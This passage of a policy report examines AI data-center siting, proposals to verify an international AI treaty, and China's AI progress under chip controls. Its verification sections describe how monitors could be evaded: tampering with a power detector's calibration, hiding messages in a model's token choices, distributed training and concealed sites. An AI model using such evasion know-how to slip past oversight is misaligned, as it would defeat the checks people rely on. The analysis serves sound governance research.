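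Heatmap, a news and research company, counted at least 25 projects cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, four times as many as in 2024. Together they would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, nearly as much as the campus planned in Abu Dhabi. Developers often apply in several places for a data center they intend to build once, so the country will not necessarily lose that much future capacity. Many requests for power in Ohio turned out to be speculative. In 2025 the state's regulator made new data centers commit to paying for most of the power they asked for, whether or not they used it, and requests to the utility AEP Ohio fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13.

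When a data center is refused, the effect on total computing capacity depends on what is in short supply. If chips are scarce, the developer puts the same chips in another building, and the total barely changes. If grid connections are scarce, losing a site that has one can cause years of delay, and the total falls until someone builds another. In its *World Energy Outlook*, as Asianet Newsable summarized it in November 2026, the International Energy Agency expects data centers to double their electricity use to about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, but finds that slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging and memory are holding back growth. Planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can support. In a 2025 report, the agency estimated that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of planned projects worldwide, and that new transmission lines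 take four to eight years to build in advanced economies.

The part of Loudoun's pause that covers substations may do more than the part that covers data centers. Even in Loudoun, the owner of an existing building can usually replace its chips with faster ones without a hearing.

Local refusals are also more likely to slow the growth of ordinary cloud services than the training of the most capable models. Cloud regions need several buildings close to one another, and Northern Virginia has the largest cluster in the world, so a customer's second or third building there can't easily go to Nebraska instead. A site for training large models can go to a place like Nebraska because it needs cheap land and a great deal of power but not nearby users. The biggest campuses are already in places such as New Carlisle, Indiana, and Memphis, and a developer who can't find a site in America might look to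 the Gulf.

### Building permits and AI safety

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would stop construction of new AI data centers nationwide until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its economic gains with workers, and protect communities from higher bills and environmental damage. It would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without similar safeguards. Neither chamber had passed it by early December, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

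The export ban makes the proposal more serious than a county pause, because without it American companies could build in Johor or Riyadh instead. The main way around the ban would be to use chips made in China, which are still few. The moratorium would then probably reduce the world's computing capacity, and the industry would have a strong reason to accept a safety law. But any gain in safety would come entirely from that law. A weak law would let construction resume without making the models safer, and if Congress passed nothing, the data centers already running could go on training new models.

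No American county or state is known to have issued a building permit with conditions on the AI work done inside. Virginia's counties would struggle to defend such a condition, because they have only the powers that the state gives them. They would also struggle to enforce it, because a county planner can measure noise from the fence but has no way to check which model a tenant is training, and the tenant may change every few months. Singapore comes closest to setting such conditions, since its government already chooses among applicants. It has so far judged them on energy and economic benefit, but it could add a requirement to test models.

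Local approval gives the public a chance to object that the other levers do not. Officials decide on export licenses mostly out of public view, but anyone who lives nearby can attend a zoning hearing, which takes place before the building exists, when a refusal is least disruptive. In Granville and Piqua, residents with no technical training or lobbyist stopped some of the world's richest companies from building in their towns. People who want AI to develop more slowly have few other chances to vote on it.

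The limits they vote for measure size, however, and a small data center can do a lot. One that stays just under the 25-megawatt cap in Defiance or Sunbury has about 20 megawatts for servers after cooling, which is enough for some 15,700 H100s. At 35% of their rated speed:

10^25 ÷ (15,700 × 10^15 × 0.35) = 1.8 × 10^6 seconds, or about three weeks

Such a site would need that long to train a model that reaches the EU's threshold. A 30-megawatt data center would be illegal in the same town even if it only stored photographs.

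## Checking an AI treaty through data centers

An Ohio town can limit a data center to 25 megawatts, but its officials can't tell which model a tenant is training. Inspectors enforcing a treaty between governments would face the same problem, and the operator misleading them might be a state with its own chip laboratories and spies. Researchers have designed many ways to check compliance. Most are for agreements that would ban training runs above a certain size, or require developers to declare their large AI workloads and run no others.

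No government has agreed to such checks. In April 2026, Ansari described the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Four set a limit on training compute: two at 10^27 FLOP, one at 10^25 and one at 10^24. The other four focus on methods of checking and don't specify a limit.

The number matters a great deal, because it determines how much equipment a cheater would have to hide. Suppose a developer wants to finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days, with H100s working at 35% of their rated speed:

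10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 33,000 chips

The chips would draw about 48 megawatts, based on 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips plus the 14% that Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds for other computing equipment. Cooling and other losses add another 20 to 40%. Power draw at the other limits scales in proportion.

| Size of run | H100s needed for 100 days | Power, before cooling |
|---|---|---|
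| 10^27 FLOP | 330,000 | 480 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 33,000 | 48 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,300 | 4.8 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP | 330 | 0.5 MW |
| 10^23 FLOP | 33 | 0.05 MW |

The last row matters because the strictest proposal, by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and colleagues, also limits post-training (further training of a finished model) to 10^23 FLOP. Five servers could exceed that limit in 100 days.

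Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide inspectors' work into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that declared sites are used only as their operators report, and that nobody has an unreported site or a large, scattered collection of unreported chips. A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever route is easier, so doing one task well helps little without the other.

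### Counting chips at declared sites

The simplest method needs no new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that each government list its AI data centers and their chips, and that foreign inspectors visit and check a random sample against the list. Cameras and jointly monitored gates would then stop anyone from moving chips in or out between visits. The START treaty on nuclear weapons included continuous monitoring of this kind. Scher and Thiergart rate registering and counting chips as highly feasible, and estimate that both could be ready in under a year and monitored gates in under two.

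They also suggest moving chips into fewer buildings so that inspectors would have fewer places to watch. Companies could still own the chips and rent them out. In an emergency, inspectors could have the chips switched off and confirm that no power was flowing. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as the most reliable check, because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from a single point.

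Switching off the chips would also stop hospitals, banks and everyone else from using them, so inspectors need a way to let permitted work continue. Counting chips can't provide one, because 100,000 chips answering users' questions today can begin a banned training run tonight without being moved.

### Repeating part of a training run

Inspectors could use the copies, called checkpoints, that developers save of an unfinished model. If a developer also records the data and code it used between checkpoints, an inspector can pick a stretch of the training run at random, repeat it on another computer from the first checkpoint, and compare the result with the second. If the record is false, the two should not match. Yonadav Shavit, who adapted this idea for regulators in 2023, proposed that the chips save snapshots, which inspectors would compare with the developer's account.

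Inspectors would need to repeat only a small share of the recorded computation. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), if 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Repeating 1% of a 10^26 FLOP run would take about 330 H100s 100 days.

Repeated calculations may not match exactly, however, because chips round numbers and the result can change slightly with the order in which they add them. Inspectors therefore have to accept small differences, and a cheater can try to hide something within that margin. This problem is shrinking, because the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software in 2026 that makes a large model's calculations repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed.

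Secrecy is a harder problem, because the inspectors' computer needs the developer's code, data and model weights, which Scher and Thiergart say a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. They suggest using a data center that both sides trust and that reports only whether the work matched, but they call this "a tall order". One scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford University report, also needs a jointly verified data center, as well as purpose-built hardware inside the sites it checks.

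Even a perfect match shows only that the declared work took place. To show that no other work did, the operator has to account for all its chips' time. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and inspectors can account for 95% of their hours. The remaining 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips running full-time, which could perform 1.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. The operator could therefore break the 10^25 limit at the declared site without falsifying any records.

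### Chips that sign reports, and sensors that watch them

A chip could report its activity using the same kind of secret key that location checks use, and recent chips such as the H100 already contain one. When the chip starts, it checks that its built-in software is genuine. It can then calculate a hash of the program it has loaded and sign the hash with its key. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. An inspector who trusts the key can confirm which program the chip was running without seeing the program.

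Cloud companies use this technology to protect their customers from one another, so its designers did not have to worry much about an owner taking the chip apart. Ansari also notes that existing versions have trouble covering jobs that run across many chips, as large training runs always do. Scher and Thiergart propose enclosing an AI server in a tamper-proof box with a small secure processor that monitors the chips and disables them if someone opens the box. They estimate that one version could be ready in less than two years and fitted to existing servers.

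Both sides would have to trust whoever made the equipment. China would rely on boxes around American chips, and the United States on boxes that Chinese engineers helped design. Ansari considers it implausible that even a powerful state would break open thousands of chips one by one. He thinks a hidden flaw added during design or manufacture is more dangerous, because it would affect every copy. He recommends hardware that shows signs of tampering, since nobody is likely to build a chip that a state can't tamper with.

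Inspectors could measure the current a chip draws instead of relying on the chip's own electronics. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one Nvidia H200, with a probe clamped around its power supply. He recorded the current while the chip did permitted work (answering requests or sitting idle) and trained a detector on those recordings alone. The detector would flag anything that looked different, so he didn't need examples of every way to cheat.

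The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training that he inserted between stretches of permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But a cheater can defeat the detector by tampering with the recordings used to set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, the detector missed every window of one kind of hidden training, and its behavior on permitted work gave no sign of the problem. Inspectors would have to be sure what a chip was doing while they made the recordings, which would again require them to see the operator's code.

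The experiment used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the most capable ones. Kimpson also did not test the detector against an operator who keeps adjusting a disguise to evade it. The detector still did better than earlier ones, some of which missed half or more of the training when the disguise was unfamiliar.

### A fingerprint of everything that enters and leaves

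Cankaya and colleagues propose watching the building's connection to the outside world. A developer that secretly trains a model in a declared data center usually wants to take it out, so their device sits on the link and records a fingerprint of everything that passes through. It would work like this:

1. The device sits behind the gateway that decrypts traffic from the internet, so it can process the actual contents.
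2. It overwrites parts of each packet, such as the random numbers in its header, where a sender could hide a message. The replacement numbers come from a digital coin flip in which each side commits to a value before seeing the other's.
3. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
4. It calculates a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the inspectors. The operator keeps the contents.
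5. Later the inspectors pick some hashes, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it and repeats the computation.

Optical splitters, which divide a beam of light between two fibres, give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends, so the two sides don't need a processor that both trust. The operator can check that the inspectors receive only hashes, and the inspectors can check that the operator hasn't changed them.

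Cankaya and colleagues calculated how much information could still leak. The largest leak is in the model's answers. A language model often has several reasonable choices for the next word, and an operator could choose among them to spell out a hidden message. Repeating the computation detects most such choices, which leaves about 0.1 bits per token. For a site with 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, the leak is

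200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leak out in less than three days. This assumes that all the chips are busy and that the operator controls every answer, but even at a tenth of the rate it would take only a little over three weeks. Faking hardware failures leaks far less, about a thousand bits a day.

These figures are estimates, and nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. The design assumes that data can leave the building only through the monitored link, but someone inside could send it out by hidden radio or over the power line, or carry it out on a hard drive. The device also wouldn't stop the secret computation. A developer who keeps the model in the building and sends out only its answers needs very little capacity. At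 40 million bits a second, the leak would carry 2,500 answers of 500 tokens every second.

### Slowing the links between chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer a cruder restriction. Inspectors would divide a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. A group could still answer questions over a slow link, because text takes little bandwidth. Training a large model across groups would be much harder, because the groups would have to keep exchanging updates. With a limit of one gigabit a second, exchanging a terabyte of updates would take more than two hours, while a training step normally takes seconds. Inspectors could enforce the limit by checking cables and network equipment, without seeing any code.

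Checking a treaty through data centers is vulnerable to distributed training, in which groups of chips work separately and combine their results only occasionally. INTELLECT-1, a model trained this way, exchanged updates once every 38 minutes. Ansari cites companies that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Updates for a model that size come to about 20 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit link carries in under three minutes, so a one-gigabit limit would hardly have slowed the training. It would slow the training of a terabyte-sized model much more. It is still unclear whether distributed methods can produce models as capable as the best ones, but a state evading a treaty could accept wasting considerable computing power.

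### Finding a site that nobody declared

Cooling equipment usually gives a large data center away. Epoch AI's researchers begin with news reports, permits and satellite images, and look for a building with cooling units outside, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count the cooling units and their fans and compare them with the specifications of hundreds of products. The estimate then comes from a simple formula:

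computing power = cooling per unit × number of units ÷ overhead for heat from other equipment

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two fans each. The researchers' model estimated the towers' total capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. Where another estimate was available, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. The researchers calculate that their estimates of a site's computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

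That is good for an outsider, but a site that Epoch AI puts at 200 megawatts could easily be using 150 or 250. The 48-megawatt run described above would fit within that uncertainty. Satellite images can therefore be used to find a large building and estimate its rough size, but they can't show that a known site has no spare chips doing something else.

Some mistakes are much larger. The model's first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts because the researchers had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had located 46% of the world's AI compute, but the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79%. Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, so a treaty body with more money and access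 would find more.

Satellite monitoring starts to miss data centers below about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which software that recognizes data centers in satellite images found every site above that size and missed all four below it. Large sites need cooling towers, which stand out next to a small building. A one-megawatt site can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

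Electricity records won't reliably reveal a hidden data center. Data centers draw power steadily day and night, but so do paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines. A site drawing 100 kilowatts, enough for about 70 H100s before cooling, would be hard to pick out among millions of commercial customers. Inspectors would also need the utility's cooperation, which a state hiding a site would be unlikely to encourage.

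An operator who tries to hide a data center could avoid detection better than these figures suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether thermal, acoustic or visual surveillance could find data centers on the seabed. It is unclear whether anyone could build one there large enough to train the most capable models.

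### The same run on newer chips, in ten places

The earlier figure of 33,000 chips is for the H100, a 2022 design, working with 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's newer B300 is about two and a half times as fast and needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power. Most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI, and that doubles the speed of either chip.

| Chips for 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | Number | Power, before cooling |
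|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit numbers | 33,000 | 48 MW |
| H100, 8-bit numbers | 16,700 | 24 MW |
| B300, 16-bit numbers | 13,000 | 30 MW |
| B300, 8-bit numbers | 6,600 | 15 MW |

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page estimates that the site has the computing power of 199,000 H100s and uses 237 megawatts. At that ratio, the run would need 20 megawatts on Google's chips. Epoch AI projects that the site will have the computing power of 904,000 H100s and use 395 megawatts by late 2028. The same run would then need only about 7 megawatts, and satellites can't reliably detect a site that small.

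A cheater doesn't have to wait until 2028. Dividing the 15-megawatt version among ten sites leaves each with about 660 B300s and 1.5 megawatts. If the sites exchanged a terabyte of updates every 38 minutes, the interval INTELLECT-1 used for a much smaller model, each would need a connection of 3.5 gigabits a second, well within what a company can rent. Even if distributed training wasted half the computing power, each site would need only 3 megawatts. Training for a year instead of 100 days would cut the number of chips needed by almost three-quarters.

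Spreading the work has a cost, though, because every site needs a building, a power connection, staff and deliveries. If inspectors had a 10% chance of discovering any one of them, they would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

Finding one site could lead to the others, since they have to communicate. A state would probably choose a few medium-sized sites, or hide the chips inside military or industrial buildings that already use a lot of power.

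### Following the chips and the people

Because small sites are hard to find, Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips than the buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and three companies make the high-speed memory they need. Inspectors could watch these plants and follow each new chip to a monitored data center, using checks on the chip's location to help. If a factory refused inspection, the parties could stop supplying it. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a secret factory for such chips in the next few years.

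Chips sold before a treaty are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which attributes 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to particular companies. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. If these were as fast as H100s, they could carry out 30 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. Once tracking worked, no new chips would join this hidden stock, so it would gradually age and shrink. Starting a registry before a treaty would make the stock smaller from the beginning.

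People may report a secret project that monitoring equipment misses. Baker and colleagues propose protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, interviewing staff, and using national intelligence agencies. Suppose 200 people know about a secret project and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people it is 18%, and a government that chose loyal staff and threatened their families could reduce it much further. This method therefore works best against large projects, which satellites can also find.

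Methods based on computing power also miss improvements that need little of it. *Beyond Training* notes that a developer can make a smaller model more capable by letting it work longer on each answer. A result that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might then need only 10^24, which moves the run from the second row of the first table to the fourth. The survey rates none of its 20 ways of governing models in use as adequate against a state that operates the model itself. Training costs are also falling, so inspectors would have to lower the limit over time and look for ever smaller sites.

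Some researchers have therefore considered restricting AI research as well as training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify such restrictions, including ways to find covert projects. A few scientists with a new idea are much harder to find than 33,000 chips, and searching for them would intrude far more on academic life.

### Where the readiness ratings disagree

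Scher and Thiergart give each verification method a feasibility rating and a development time. Ansari sorts methods into four levels of readiness: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, and speculative. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of methods: security features in chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews, and intelligence. A complete version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

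| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips | High feasibility, under a year | Not a separate layer | Currently deployable |
| Chip registry | High feasibility, under a year | Not a separate layer | Near-term |
| Satellite images | High feasibility, under a year | A supplement only | Deployable for rough detection |
| Repeating training | Needs a data center both sides trust | Unsolved technical problems | Requires research |
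| Signed reports from chips | At least two years | Most detailed evidence, severe security problems | Requires research |
| Limits on links between groups of chips | Among the best options if needed soon | Not a separate layer | Near-term, or speculative if built into chips |
| Whistleblowers | Likely to be effective | Ready to use, effectiveness unclear | Not rated |

The sharpest disagreement is over slowing the links between chips. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart liked this method because it needs little new technology and no access to code. Ansari gives more weight to progress in distributed training since then and cites doubts about the method's long-term usefulness. His concern looks well founded for models of 10 billion parameters but less so for the largest ones, for which each exchange of data would still take hours.

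Scher and Thiergart think developers could design and test their tamper-proof box in less than two years. Ansari relies on an estimate of 18 months to four years for such hardware, plus another four years for enough of it to spread. The estimates differ partly because Scher and Thiergart would add a box to an existing server, while Ansari's estimate involves replacing the chip inside. Ansari's main conclusion is that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful because they found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they agree that people can get around the chip and sensor layers until more research is done.

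The Oxford report concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and some with existing hardware. Similarly, Scher and Thiergart observe that physical access can often replace a missing technology. Verification can start almost at once if a government admits foreign inspectors and cameras to its data centers, but otherwise it has to wait years for equipment that reveals less to outsiders. Much of the disagreement over whether verification is ready is therefore about how much access states would accept.

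### Why nuclear inspectors have an easier job

The International Atomic Energy Agency is the obvious model for checking an AI treaty. Its inspectors count declared nuclear material, visit sites, install cameras and take environmental samples. Governments accept this partly because inspectors can answer a narrow question without learning a weapon's design. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off.

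The trusted data center and the hashes are meant to give the same kind of narrow answer, but AI leaves less evidence than nuclear weapons do. Border detectors can pick up radioactive material, whereas a smuggled AI chip looks like other computer equipment. Specks of uranium can show years later what a building was used for, while a chip whose memory was cleared after a banned run looks the same as one used to recommend videos. Destroying a warhead removes it, but nobody can confirm that a developer has deleted every copy of a model.

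The IAEA also can't punish anyone. It mostly refers apparent violations to governments through the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can block action. An AI inspectorate would have the same weakness, and both the United States and China have a veto. The parties would have to agree in advance what happens after a violation, or be left with sanctions and the kind of sabotage MAIM envisages. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so that inspectors wouldn't have to prove what was happening inside a site they couldn't enter.

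An agreement between the United States and China would expose them unequally. The United States holds about 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 and would have to open far more buildings to inspection, including those where its companies keep their most valuable models. China would open fewer, but it would probably have to accept evidence from American chips and explain where its smuggled chips are. Scher and Thiergart assume that the great powers would share a degree of political will like that in the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Without it, only two of their quickest methods, satellite images and intelligence, would be available, because the rest require a government to let inspectors in or hand over its records.

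## Chinese models built under chip controls

China's AI industry has worked under American chip controls for four years, the longest test so far of whether withholding equipment from a country keeps it from developing advanced AI. Its companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, yet their best models trail the best American ones by months rather than years. Both supporters and opponents of the controls cite this record.

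### How far behind the models are

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights on November 4. The model has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far it trails the best closed models on public sale by finding the first closed model to score as high on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which reached the score 64 days before Moonshot published the weights and 93 days before December 3.

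The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so any figure depends on the date it was measured. Most of the major open-weight models that Raschka lists from 2024 onward were two to six months behind on the day of their release.

Other comparisons tend to give longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results on a general index and on hacking tasks. The British government's AI Security Institute reports its own hacking tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In *America and China*, published in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, the analyst Dan Wang gives a broader judgment of how far American developers lead.

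| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index, December 3, 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| Best open-weight models, general index, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking tests (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, hacking tasks, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese developers overall, November 2026 (Wang) | 6 to 9 months |

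The GLM models come from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found that GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

The trend is unclear. AISI's estimate of the gap narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, while Epoch AI's average for all tasks rose from 3 months to 4. All of these measurements compare public releases, and leading American developers keep stronger models private, so the true gap is probably wider.

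### How far behind the chips are

Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Huawei's new Ascend 950 is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300 and half as fast as the 2022 H100. Altogether, Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

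The Council on Foreign Relations estimated a similar 4% for 2026 and expected the share to fall to 2% in 2027, even if Huawei doubled its output to 4 million chips. The main obstacle is manufacturing, because American and allied controls stop Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, from buying the machines that print the densest circuits. Somala and Bye don't expect China to build its own before 2030 and think Huawei will stay about four years behind until then.

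Weaker chips also need more electricity to do the same work. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that about 113,000 Ascend chips at Huawei's Inner Mongolia site do the work of 81,000 H100s (range 36,000 to 141,000). If the site's four AI buildings are similar in size, the three now running can supply about 215 megawatts. That is 2.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, roughly three times the figure for Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, so it can meet this extra demand more easily than most countries could.

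Chinese companies have made up part of the shortage by renting chips in foreign data centers. In October 2026 ServerNews, a Russian trade site, cited a South China Morning Post report that this remote access was giving China the equivalent of about a million H100s that year and would give it 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Chinese companies themselves owned the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. The forecast predates the November rule that requires licenses for large rentals.

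Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the company's difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The Institute for Progress quotes this remark in arguing for stricter controls. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having had less computing power for training than its closed rivals. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power. These statements are fairly credible because companies seeking investors and customers don't usually advertise a weakness.

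### Why the gap in models is smaller

Matching an AI result costs less than reaching it first. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science with OpenAI's o3 model cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when a result is new, but less than fivefold a year after two years.

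This turns a shortage of chips into a delay. If the computing needed for a result falls by a factor *g* each year, a developer with 1/*N* of the leader's computing can afford the result after

lag in years = ln *N* ÷ ln *g*

Estimates of the American advantage in compute vary. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a factor of five, Wang uses seven, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) uses nine.

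| American advantage | Cost falls 3-fold a year | 13-fold | 75-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 18 months | 7.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 7 times | 21 months | 9 months | 5.5 months |
| 9 times | 24 months | 10 months | 6 months |

The two columns on the right are similar to the lags that testers observe, but they are based on the price of running models, not the cost of training them. Those prices also fall because chips improve, competitors cut their margins and investors cover losses. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to isolate the contribution of better algorithms and puts it at about threefold a year. At that rate Chinese models should be a year and a half to two years behind, so something else must account for a year or more of the difference.

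Published methods account for some of the progress Chinese developers have made under chip controls. A developer that reads how others solved a problem can skip their failed experiments. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes Moonshot's previous model as good execution on known techniques by a company with far fewer resources than OpenAI or Anthropic. DeepSeek in turn published a detailed account of how it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the first version of the controls.

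Developers can also use a technique called distillation, in which they send a stronger model many questions and train their own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the steady lag of a few months is a sign of distillation, because it matches the time needed to copy an American model and release the result. This evidence is weak because, by the formula above, a rival with a constant fraction of the leader's compute would also trail by a constant number of months without copying anything.

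China also had more chips than the controls were meant to allow. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 by 2021, the year before the controls began. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, High-Flyer had spent about $180 million on two data centers when only four other Chinese companies had as many chips. Others bought smuggled chips.

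National totals also exaggerate the gap between individual developers. The AI Futures Project points out that both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. A developer that concentrates its chips on one model can therefore compete with a rival that has more chips but spreads them across video, search, customer service and dozens of research projects.

Chips alone don't produce a leading model. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, yet in December 2026 its open-weight model, Ergo, matched a score that Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. That put Amazon about three months behind Moonshot.

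### What the shortage still costs China

A good model is useful only if there are chips to run it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to remote employees, whose number depends on a country's computing power. If two countries had equally good models but one could run seven times as many copies, that country would benefit more. Deployment also brings in revenue, which pays for more chips.

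Developers need computing power for experiments as well as for the final training run. Suppose a developer wants to test 70 ideas, and each test takes 1,000 chips for a week. A developer with 70,000 chips can finish in one week, while a rival with 10,000 needs seven. Parrack expects this advantage to grow as AI systems do more of the research, because each additional chip can then be used to run AI researchers as well as experiments.

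A follower can avoid much of this expense by waiting for others to publish or release their results, but a leader has to pay for its own failures. China's short lag is therefore weak evidence that its companies could take the lead and keep it. Even pooling all the chips in China at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones, would have given them only about 2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than the 1.74 million that OpenAI used by itself.

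### China without the controls

No country similar to China escaped the controls, so there is nothing to compare it with directly. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that computing costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would have without the controls. It also cites reports that they spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. Together these imply a disadvantage of

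4 × 1.6 = 6.4 times

Without the controls, the gap would have been 4 times instead of 6.4 times. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the gap, the controls' share of it is ln 1.6 ÷ ln 6.4, or about a quarter, however fast costs fall. By this estimate, the controls account for about one month of a four-month lag, and China's smaller budgets account for the rest.

That estimate assumes that Chinese companies would have spent the same amount if every chip had been on sale. Liang's remark suggests that DeepSeek would have spent more, and CSIS argues that China might be in the lead without the controls. But Kyle Chan, in 2026 testimony published by Brookings, blamed China's lag on limited capital as well as the controls. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. The effect of the controls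 could thus be anywhere from a month to the whole American lead, depending on how much Chinese investors would have spent on the chips they couldn't buy.

Prices offer little evidence of a severe shortage. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found that Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. But a company can sell below cost to win customers, and a price doesn't show how many customers it could serve. Rationing is better evidence: DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from developers for almost three weeks in February 2025 because it lacked server capacity. However, American companies also limit usage, and rationing can result from a product's popularity.

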